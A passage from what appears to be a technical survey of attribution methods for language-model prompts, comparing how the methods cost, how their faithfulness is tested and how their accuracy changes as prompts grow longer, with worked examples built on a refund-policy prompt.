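Suppose the average distance within each group is 0.3. If the average distance between groups is also 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the replacement had no visible effect. If the distance between groups is 0.5, the score is 0.4. DBSA also reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the token had no influence. At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 100 tokens without influence would produce about five false alarms, so an engineer who tests many tokens needs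 a stricter threshold.

Rauba and colleagues demonstrate DBSA on examples but don't test whether its scores are faithful. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, though they would still be the darkest words on a heat map without p-values.

Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words of that medical prompt on seven models. The rank correlation between any two models was at most 0.44, and it was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They attribute the low correlations to differences between the models, but sampling noise could also have contributed.

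Because DBSA makes small replacements, it could give the rule in the refund prompt a score of zero even though deleting the rule matters. For example, changing "30" to "31" wouldn't affect a customer on day 40. The scores also have no direction, so a large one doesn't show whether the replies moved towards "No".

Larger units are more practical for long prompts. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends SHAP and LIME to long texts and written replies. LIME is an older method that also fits a simple model to perturbed inputs. On summaries and question answering, the paper reports more faithful explanations than the alternatives, including the model's own account of its answer, which an engineer with a closed model might otherwise ask for.

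### What the runs cost

The table compares the number of runs for a short prompt and a long one. For sampled replies, it assumes 20 per version.

| Method | Runs for n segments | n = 5 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | 101 |
| Leave-one-out and every pair | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 16 | 5,051 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | about 10³⁰ |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | 32 | 32 or more |
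| Leave-one-out with sampled replies | 20(n + 1) | 120 | 2,020 |

Five segments have only 32 possible combinations, so the model can run them all and nothing needs to be estimated. For a prompt with 100 segments of 100 tokens each, leave-one-out requires the model to read about a million tokens to explain one reply. Noiser requires even more computation because it works on single tokens, and its search and scoring take at least 20 runs per token.

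Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways of making leave-one-out cheaper:

- **Caching.** A prompt without its 50th segment begins with the same 49 segments as the full prompt, so the software can reuse the stored keys and values for those. This saves half the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Working down from large segments.** The software scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and then scores their sentences. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two paragraphs reduces 100 deletions to 30, and the last 20 use a much shorter prompt.
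- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates how likely the large model's reply is with each segment missing. The large model can then recheck the top candidates.

On a question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Together, the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and the resulting scores were closer to the large model's leave-one-out scores than those from earlier methods.

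The high agreement between models contrasts with Rauba and colleagues' results, but the two tests differ a lot. Liu and colleagues used related models, a fixed reply and questions whose answers were in the text. A substitute model may be less reliable when a rule conflicts with an example, so the recheck on the large model matters more in that case. The paragraph shortcut can also miss a faulty instruction that appears in two paragraphs, because both can score low and the software then discards them before scoring any sentences.

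A theoretical result from November 2026 concerns how many runs are necessary at all. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that an algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out value with a number of model evaluations that doesn't depend on n. For an error proportional to ε, the number grows as:

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

They also proved that no algorithm of this kind can do better, apart from a constant factor.

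The proof assigns each segment a scaling factor that gradually reduces its influence on attention from full strength to zero. A single gradient gives the initial effect of lowering each factor, but the effect may change nonlinearly as the factor falls further, which is why gradients mispredict deletions. The algorithm estimates this nonlinearity by lowering all the factors together in random proportions. The stability assumption requires the higher-order terms, which describe the nonlinearity and the interactions between segments, to shrink quickly. This limits the total nonlinearity, so only a limited number of segments can be highly nonlinear, however long the prompt is. The algorithm identifies those segments and measures each one directly.

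For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215 evaluations, multiplied by an unspecified constant, and each evaluation involves gradients and higher derivatives. The algorithm would therefore save computation only for prompts with many hundreds or thousands of segments. Liaw and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. After they set that passage aside and measured it directly, the terms for the remaining passages shrank over the four orders they checked, as stability requires. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 direct deletions might have been faster.

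The algorithm needs the model's weights, and it hides segments from attention instead of deleting them. It also estimates leave-one-out values, so two copies of a wrong example would still both score close to zero.

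## Testing whether a score is faithful

Researchers usually test attribution scores by removing the text with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes. They do this because nobody knows in advance which parts of a prompt drove an output, so there are no correct scores to compare against. The result depends on how much text they remove, what they replace it with and what they compare the change with.

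### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them as follows:

comprehensiveness = P(output | full input) − P(output | input without the top-scored text)

sufficiency = P(output | full input) − P(output | top-scored text alone)

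If the scores are faithful, removing the text they mark as important should make the output much less likely (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only that text should leave the output likely (low sufficiency). Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

Suppose one heat map of the refund prompt ranks the worked example first and another ranks the rule first. The customer's question stays in place throughout, and the numbers are invented:

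| Top-scored line | P(Yes) without it | Comprehensiveness | P(Yes) with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Rule | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The first map does better on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because "Yes" becomes more likely once the rule no longer counteracts the example.

Both measures work only if high-scored text supports the output. An unsigned score such as the gradient norm could correctly rank the rule first and still get a comprehensiveness of −0.10. For unsigned scores, the size of the change in either direction is a fairer test.

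For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They did the same with random scores, averaged over 10 runs. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Readers need the random result to see that attention's 0.129 is a modest success. On a dataset of medical trials, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random scores.

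### Deletion curves

A deletion curve shows the whole process instead of a few cut-off points. The tester removes text in order of its score, from highest to lowest, and records the output's probability after each removal. Here are two possible orders for the refund prompt, with the role line and the question left in place:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Average fall |
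|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, tone, rule | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rule, tone, example | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Both curves end at the same point because the same three lines have been removed, but they differ in how early the probability falls. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) defines comprehensiveness as this average fall, counting the starting point as a fall of zero. An insertion curve measures sufficiency in a similar way, by adding text to an empty input, most important first.

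Other versions count how much text must be removed before the answer changes, which is closer to what a prompt writer wants to know. Removing whole sentences also makes sense for prompts, as Walker and Ewetz did in their tests of CAGE.

### When the test resembles the method

Leave-one-out scores naturally do well on any test that deletes one part at a time. Zhou and Shah prove that no other scores can beat them on two such tests. One checks whether deleting the top-scored word changes the decision, and the other measures the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of single deletions. When You et al. compared relevance propagation with leave-one-out, they used a test of the second kind.

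Comprehensiveness and sufficiency involve deleting several words together, so leave-one-out has no guaranteed win. But a program can search for the order of words that does best on them. Zhou and Shah's program builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. They tried it on film-review sentences with RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text:

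| Scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The three best methods all run the model on inputs with words missing. They may score well because they explain the model better, or only because they resemble the test. Zhou and Shah lean towards the first view. The rankings they found by search also did well on other measures, including tests with known answers, and they found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting quirks of the model. They ask why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness as a measure of quality would use a method that doesn't optimise it.

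Perturbation methods don't always do better. Huang and Chan removed tokens in steps of 5% and measured how often the model's answer changed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best existing method on average was blanking out a token's internal representation, which scored 0.286, while plain attention scored 0.276. With Mistral-7B, attention was best, scoring 0.302 to the blanking method's 0.283.

Whether the circularity matters depends on the planned edit. A deletion test measures the effect of deleting a line, so if the shop plans to do that, the advantage of a method built on deletion is justified. A high score on the test is weaker evidence if the shop plans to reword the line instead.

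### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting the top-scored words from "Refunds end 30 days after purchase" might leave "end days after". Such text is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is rare in the model's training data, so the output may change because the text is broken rather than because the missing words mattered.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the measures. They trained a small detector to recognise whether a text was whole, had its top-scored words removed or consisted only of those words. Then they wrapped the detector around a BERT classifier:

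1. If the text is whole, return the classifier's normal answer.
2. If the top-scored words are missing, give the original answer a probability of zero.
3. If only the top-scored words remain, give the original answer a probability of one.

The wrapper almost never changes the answer to a normal film review, and the highlighted words stay the same, but it raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it. No ordinary model contains such a detector, but the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on cut-up text, which is all that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure, can be unrelated to its behaviour on whole text.

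Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that unnatural text can cause a chat model to refuse, which would make the missing words appear to have a large effect. A model may also supply the missing information from memory. Rezaee and colleagues found that this limits comprehensiveness when models write biographies, because the model can still produce plausible text after the relevant sentence is deleted. Similarly, a refund model might have learned that 30 days is a common limit, so deleting the rule could have little effect even if the model had been using it.

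### Training on damaged inputs

One remedy is to train a model on damaged inputs, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. An early version, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes each method's top-scored parts from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. But the pattern of deletions can itself reveal the label. If a method always deletes the last word of positive reviews, the new model can learn that a missing last word means "positive".

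Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this leak by choosing the gaps at random:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. To test a set of scores, remove a random selection of the top-scored parts, never exceeding that share.
3. Measure how much the copy's accuracy falls.

With a limit of 10%, the test removes at most 40 tokens from a 400-token prompt. If a method marks 100 tokens as important, the software draws 40 of them at random and repeats the draw.

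Zheng and colleagues checked their test, F-Fidelity, by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good set of scores. A sound test should rank the noisier versions lower. In one image experiment, the ordinary deletion test ranked the versions in nearly reverse order, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. On two text datasets with LSTMs, an older kind of network, both tests recovered the order almost perfectly. F-Fidelity therefore has a clear advantage only on images, and its value for prompts has yet to be shown.

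Hsia and colleagues also object on principle that a retrained model is no longer the model someone wanted to explain. This objection applies to F-Fidelity's fine-tuned copy too, though less strongly because every method is tested on the same copy. A team that rents access to a closed model can't make such a copy.

### Replacing text instead of deleting it

The other remedy is to change the text instead of the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines sufficiency with a general replacement function, so the tester has to choose what replaces the removed tokens.

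Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this choice matters for Gemma-2b on film-review sentences. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it more surprising than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of untouched sentences would qualify. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

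| Change to the top-scored tokens | Out-of-distribution, model fine-tuned on the task | Out-of-distribution, general chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Erase them | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Put a mask token in their place | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Have another model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The chat version is closer to what prompt writers use, and masking almost always gave it an abnormal input. Much of the older evidence comes from fine-tuned classifiers and may not apply to chat models.

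Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh test a score by masking the 10% of tokens it ranks highest and asking an editor model to fill the gaps so that the answer changes. If the answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. Better scores should require less masking. With a fine-tuned Gemma and one of the editors, the average share of film-review tokens masked was 33.5% for gradient norm, 35.5% for leave-one-out, 40.5% for gradient times input and 44.6% for random scores. SHAP (44.1%) and integrated gradients (45.7%) did about as well as random scores. On news articles, every method came within about two percentage points of random.

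SHAP did well in Zhou and Shah's deletion test but badly in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments. The two studies used different models, and integrated gradients used only five steps, so the results are only loosely comparable. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rankings also changed when they switched from rewriting text with an editor model to cruder replacements, while different editor models gave consistent rankings.

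Rewriting has its own bias because the editor is given the answer it should produce. It can replace a harmless word with "terrible" and flip the model's verdict on a film. This shows that a word in that position can control the answer, but it doesn't prove that the original word did.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids picking any single replacement. It averages over every token that could stand in a position, weighted by how likely the model considers each one there:

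score = ln( P(reply | prompt) / average of P(reply | prompt with token v in that position) )

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "30" in the refund rule, 20% to "14" and 20% to "60", and that P(Yes) would be 0.80, 0.78 and 0.95 respectively. The weighted average is 0.826, so the score for "30" is ln(0.80/0.826) = −0.03. "30" hardly seems to matter, mostly because the model already assigned it a high probability. The method also suits single tokens better than sentences, which have far too many possible replacements.

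### Comparing top-scored tokens with random ones

If every way of changing the text does some damage, a tester can apply the same damage to randomly chosen tokens and look at the difference. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test on this idea. They keep the top-scored 20% of tokens, change the rest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (P with only the top tokens − P for an empty input) / (P for the full input − P for an empty input)

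In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. Attention scores pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive", which alone give 0.72. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, so the two words preserve 79% of the full sentence's increase over the empty input.

Retention means little without a comparison to other words. ICE draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and calculates retention for each. If the top-scored words have higher retention than 46 of the 50 sets, their win rate is 92%. Scores with no information about the model should have a win rate of about 50%. For the same text, gradient scores ranked "a" and "movie" highest, and these words had lower retention than every random set.

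A win rate for one text is still uncertain. ICE's p-value is the number of random sets that did at least as well, plus one, divided by 51. For 46 wins out of 50, the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Averages over many texts are much more reliable.

Basu and Chakraborty tested two attribution methods, attention and gradients, on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, for a total of 56 configurations. The tasks were judging short sentences from film reviews, judging long film reviews, deciding how two sentences relate logically, and sorting news by topic. They used 500 texts per task.

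When the test deleted the other tokens, 18 of the 56 configurations had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients, half of all gradient configurations, and four used attention. Basu and Chakraborty call such scores anti-faithful, which is too strong for many of them, because nine of the 18 were within five percentage points of chance and only two were below 40%. Even so, a heat map that does no better than randomly chosen tokens is useless for deciding what to edit.

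They then repeated the test with replacement. Instead of deleting the other tokens, they filled the gaps with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that reveal the label. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence pairs | 85.2% | 74.0% |
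| Qwen 2.5 7B, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, attention's result changes from excellent under deletion to worse than chance under replacement. Gradient scores for the same model and task stayed at about 83% under both versions, so replacement also reversed the ranking of the two methods. This is an extreme case. Across the three tasks with short texts, the median gap between versions for attention was only 1.7 percentage points, and deletion usually gave the higher figure. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review.

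Replacement isn't necessarily the better test, since borrowed text can contain its own evidence, such as praise from another review that competes with the words under test. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and trusting the scores most when the two versions agree, as they do for Qwen on sentence pairs.

For three models on the sentence-pair task, they also measured how much the top-scored tokens overlapped with the words people had marked as evidence. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between -0.04 and 0.04 for every model and method, so heat maps that matched human judgement were no more likely to be faithful.

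Papers on some new methods still rely mainly on human-like judgement as evidence. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) graded token rankings against GPT-4.1's list of the words that matter most for a label. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 about as well as they agreed with each other, so the lists are a fair record of what looks important. A high grade is therefore evidence that a ranking is plausible, but it can't establish that the ranking is faithful, because the model may not have used those words.

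In one of ICE's smaller experiments, Basu and Chakraborty changed only the wording of the instruction to GPT-2. On short film-review sentences, attention's win rate was 72.7% with the standard instruction and 43.4% with a minimal one. On sentence pairs, the gradient's win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording. GPT-2 is old and performed these tasks poorly, but the results are a reason to repeat a faithfulness check after a major prompt rewrite.

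The main tests cover only classification, with inputs cut at 512 tokens and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The attention scores are averages over all layers and heads, which is a crude way to use attention, and the tests on larger models leave out integrated gradients. ICE also measures only whether the top-scored tokens are enough to preserve an answer, while someone debugging a prompt more often wants to know whether removing them changes it. The choice to keep 20% of tokens also affects the results. For GPT-2 on German texts, the gradient's win rate was 54.5% when the test kept 10% of tokens and 42.0% when it kept half.

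### Soft metrics and the amount of text kept

Removing only the top 20% ignores most of the scores. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed soft versions of the two measures that use all of them. Each score must lie between 0 and 1 and serves as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps a token with a score of 0.9 in 90% of trials and sets its embedding to zero in the rest. The comprehensiveness test does the reverse, keeping that token in only 10% of trials.

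The software then measures the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. Soft sufficiency is the share of the possible damage that the kept tokens prevent:

soft sufficiency = (distance for an all-zero input − distance for the partly zeroed input) / distance for an all-zero input

Negative results count as zero, and higher is better.

Huang and Chan found that this design favors methods with higher average scores, even if the scores are meaningless, because the average determines how much text is kept. In a 100-token prompt, a method with an average score of 0.8 keeps about 80 tokens, and one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20.

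They saw this happen on long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table simply by keeping more words. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, also benefited.

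Their correction, first released in January 2026, makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. The software raises each score to a power α and adjusts α until the average reaches a chosen target:

average of (scoreᵢ)^α = target share

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.47. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.33. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the test now keeps about a third of them. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

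With the correction, random scores fall to last place on average sufficiency for both main models, but the revised paper finds no dominant method among the others. On Llama, the other methods average between 0.459 and 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. In the short-review results that Huang and Chan plot, most methods beat random scores only when the test keeps at least half the text. They can't say whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Either explanation is a problem for someone who wants to look only at the darkest few words of a heat map.

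The results for comprehensiveness are weaker still. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.779, higher than plain attention's 0.768. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores were higher than those from integrated gradients and gradient times input.

The original soft metrics are still in use. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a method based on second derivatives, uses them for its main results, though it reports the same ranking under several older measures. Comparing methods across papers therefore requires knowing whether each paper controlled the amount of text kept. The correction doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because a prompt with zeroed embeddings is still unlike any text.

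### A check to run on one's own prompts

Published rankings of attribution methods vary with the model, the task and the test, so a team that relies on a heat map should test it on the team's own failing prompts. The check below needs about 30 of these prompts, each with many segments, and a target such as Δ, the gap between the logits of the wrong answer and the wanted answer.

1. For each prompt, find the segment with the highest score.
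2. Draw another segment at random, or a run of neighbouring ones, with about the same number of tokens. Leave out the user's question.
3. Delete the top segment and record how far Δ falls. Restore it, delete the random segment and record the same thing.
4. Repeat step 3, but replace each segment with ordinary text of the same length on an unrelated subject instead of deleting it.
5. Count the prompts in which changing the top segment had the larger effect, separately for deletion and replacement.

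The equal lengths matter because removing more text usually has a larger effect. For unsigned scores, the team should compare the size of the change in Δ and ignore its direction. Each prompt takes five runs of the model, including one on the original, so 30 prompts take 150 runs.

Scores without any information would win about 15 of the 30 comparisons. Chance alone produces 20 or more wins about 5% of the time and 21 or more about 2% of the time. Here are invented results for two heat-map methods:

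| Method | Wins with deletion | Wins with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| B | 24 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

Method A finds segments whose content matters. Method B may be finding segments whose absence breaks the prompt, such as a heading that later lines refer to. B's first result is still useful if the team plans to delete text, but it gives the team little reason to choose that segment over another for rewording.

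The replacement text should be unrelated to the question. For the refund prompt, a paragraph about parcel tracking would work, but one about warranty periods could influence the answer. Trying a second unrelated paragraph on a few prompts shows whether the choice of paragraph affects the result. The team doesn't need random draws for a five-line prompt, because it can change every line in both ways.

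## How accuracy changes as prompts grow longer

Most of the faithfulness tests described so far used short texts. A real prompt may contain a policy manual, retrieved documents and a long conversation, with only a few lines affecting a given answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution methods can still find those lines. They hid a secret in irrelevant text and asked the model to repeat it, a setup known as a needle-in-a-haystack test.

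### The hit ratio

Each test prompt has four parts:

1. A system prompt asks for short answers based on the document.
2. A long stretch of irrelevant text follows, such as an essay about a weekend on an island.
3. One sentence inside that text gives the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin".
4. A question at the end asks for the password.

The place name is invented, so the model can't know the answer from its training. The researchers first check that the model answers "Yin". They then score every prompt token for its influence on that word, scale the scores so that they sum to 1, and calculate the hit ratio:

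hit ratio = (scores on system prompt + secret + question) / total of all scores

Assuming only three parts of the prompt are relevant, a perfect method would get 100%. Uniform scoring, which gives every token the same score, gets the percentage of the prompt's tokens that are in those parts. If they contain 75 of 1,000 tokens, it gets 7.5%.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1K tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4K | Mistral 7B, 1K | Mistral 7B, 10K |
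|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization (new) | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy collapses as prompts get longer. At 10,000 tokens, AT2 did best among the existing methods, yet it assigned 94% of its total score to irrelevant text. Much of the misplaced score in these tests went to common words such as "the" and to sentence breaks.

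The table is weaker evidence for a collapse than it looks. On Mistral, the relevant parts stayed at about 72 tokens while the irrelevant text grew from about 930 tokens to 9,930. Dividing a method's hit ratio by the uniform one gives the ratio of a relevant token's average score to the average for the whole prompt. For AT2 on Mistral, this figure rose from 2.8 at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 at 10,000. The relevant tokens stood out more in the longer prompt, but their share of the total score still fell because there was so much more irrelevant text.

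The Llama 2 results show signs of a real decline. AT2's figure rose from 2.8 to 4.9 at 3,000 tokens but fell to 3.5 at 4,000, about the longest prompt the model accepts. At that length, gradient times input scored relevant tokens slightly lower than the average token.

### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues based their method on an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one prompt. Models consistently answered with the first password. When they added a positive number to the attention scores of the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model's answer changed.

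Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) searches for the tokens on which such a boost is most useful. It gives each prompt token i a bias αᵢ and adds it to the token's attention score in every head and layer, before softmax. A bias of 1 makes the token's weight 2.7 times as large relative to a token with no bias. The software then looks for the biases that minimise this loss:

loss = −log P(target | prompt, biases) + λ × sum of sigmoid(αᵢ)

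The first term falls as the target becomes more likely, and the second penalizes attention. The sigmoid function turns each bias into a number between 0 and 1, so a strongly boosted token adds almost 1 to the penalty and a strongly suppressed one adds almost 0. The constant λ, between 0.1 and 1, weights the penalty. A token keeps a high bias only if the extra attention raises the target's likelihood enough to outweigh the penalty. The final biases serve as the attribution scores.

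The search takes 50 to 200 steps, depending on prompt length, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass, while gradient norm needs only one of each in total. For a 10,000-token prompt, 200 steps process two million tokens in each direction to explain a single output token. The biases start at random values, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs. They averaged three runs but didn't report error bars.

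ABO has two drawbacks for debugging. It finds text that would make the target more likely if the model attended to it more, which isn't necessarily the text that produced the answer. Like CAGE, it also hides evidence against the target, because it lowers the bias of any token that doesn't help. For example, the 30-day rule in the refund prompt could score as low as a paragraph about parcel tracking.

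There is also some evidence against using attention boosts to measure importance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced articles, prepositions or punctuation marks with line breaks, which lowered the probability of a later word. But increasing attention to such tokens by 16% to 24% didn't improve predictions from GPT-2 and a small Llama model. These tokens may matter because of the information they pass on, and a method that only varies attention could miss their importance. The experiment used small models, short texts and the same boost for all these tokens, whereas ABO adjusts each one separately.

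### What happens after pruning

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on the order of the scores. They took long question-answering prompts, removed the lowest-scoring tokens and measured how often the model still answered correctly. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Scores | Accuracy with 50% of tokens cut | 90% cut | 95% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
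| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AtMan | 80.9% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

Gradient norm barely beats uniform scoring on the hit ratio at 10,000 tokens. Yet here, cutting the half of the prompt it marked as expendable left accuracy only about two percentage points below ABO's. The two tests used different models and tasks, but their results would differ even on the same prompt.

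Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and a method gives each of the 100 relevant tokens a score of 0.01 and each of the other 9,900 a score of 0.001. The ranking is perfect, because every relevant token scores higher than every irrelevant one. But the relevant scores add up to 1.0 and the irrelevant ones to 9.9, so the hit ratio is 1.0/10.9, or 9%. Cutting the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores would leave 1,000, including all 100 relevant ones.

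The hit ratio can also change while the ranking stays the same. Squaring every score in this example raises the hit ratio from 9% to 50%. ABO's penalty may similarly widen the gap between high and low scores, which could explain part of ABO's large lead on the hit ratio. Such rescaling can't explain its lead in the pruning test, so that lead is better evidence that ABO ranks tokens well.

A method can have a high hit ratio even when its ranking is useless. If it put 90% of its score on the question and none on the secret password, its hit ratio would be at least 90%, but pruning would delete the password. The first token of the prompt also counts as relevant because it belongs to the system prompt, so a method that scores this token highly only because it is an attention sink still gets a higher hit ratio.

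The pruning test is more informative for an engineer who looks for the darkest words on a heat map. The hit ratio matters more if the software adds up token scores by segment, because a long irrelevant segment can then outrank a short relevant one.

### How length affects the ranking

Longer prompts can make the ranking worse too, because they contain more tokens that could get a high score by chance. Suppose each irrelevant token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outranking all the relevant ones. A 1,000-token prompt would have about one irrelevant token at the top of the ranking, and a 10,000-token prompt about ten. Someone who checks only the ten highest-scoring tokens would usually find a relevant token in the first prompt but might see only irrelevant ones in the second.

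In one 4,096-token conversation, a conventionally fine-tuned model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, according to *FocuSFT* (2026). Attention sinks and favoured positions take up much of the rest, which makes attention scores less useful for distinguishing relevant text from irrelevant text.

Rollout's bias towards early text also grows with distance, because more distant tokens have more paths to add up. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) counts these paths in a 28-layer model. Information has 28 ways to reach the answer position from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10²⁷ ways from a token 100 positions back. *RIFT* therefore scores each token by its single strongest path. On prompts built from short records, a relevant token outscored an irrelevant one 95% to 99% of the time with this method and 58% to 73% with rollout. The longest prompt had 307 tokens,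 so it isn't clear whether the advantage lasts at 10,000.

### Whether irrelevant text has any influence

The hit ratio counts every score on the surrounding text as an error, which is right only if this text has no influence on the output. The researchers first checked that the models still answered correctly with the text present, but it could have slightly changed the probability of "Yin". If each of 9,900 irrelevant tokens had 1% of the influence of a relevant one, together they would have as much influence as 99 relevant tokens. Perfectly faithful scores would then give a hit ratio of about 50%.

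Jin and colleagues measured such effects directly by replacing one word at a time with another of the same kind and recording the change in the model's preference for the correct answer. They tested two different replacements for each word. Words outside the relevant records had small, noisy effects, which broadly supports the assumption. But the effects weren't pure chance, since the rank correlations between the two replacements were 0.29 to 0.43. Some of these words came from competing records, which are more likely to matter than an essay about an island.

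Large amounts of irrelevant text can also make a model fail. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites early tests in which GPT-4's recall of hidden facts declined beyond about 64,000 tokens and Claude 2.1 found only 27% of them. It also reports 100% recall for GPT-4.1 in prompts of up to a million tokens, so simple retrieval has become much more reliable. But Dangal and Shakya cite a study in which the performance of 18 leading models fell well before they reached their maximum prompt length.

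If a prompt fails because it is too long, no single line is at fault, and a heat map that spreads its scores widely may be correct. An engineer can check by removing all the text that seems irrelevant and rerunning the prompt. If the failure disappears, shortening the prompt may help more than rewording any part of it.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only retrieval. The model correctly copies one word from one sentence. In a typical debugging case, the answer is wrong, and several parts of the prompt may have contributed to it. The hit ratio results also stop at 10,000 tokens and come from models that are now old.

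The closest tests on newer models come from Pan and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, who hid several facts in each prompt and asked for two, four or eight of them. They measured how much of the evidence was among the top-scoring 10% of tokens. This measure depends only on the ranking, and random scores would get 10%. Liang and colleagues report these results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | 2 facts | 4 facts | 8 facts |
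|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one sentence at a time | 39% | 9% | 1% |
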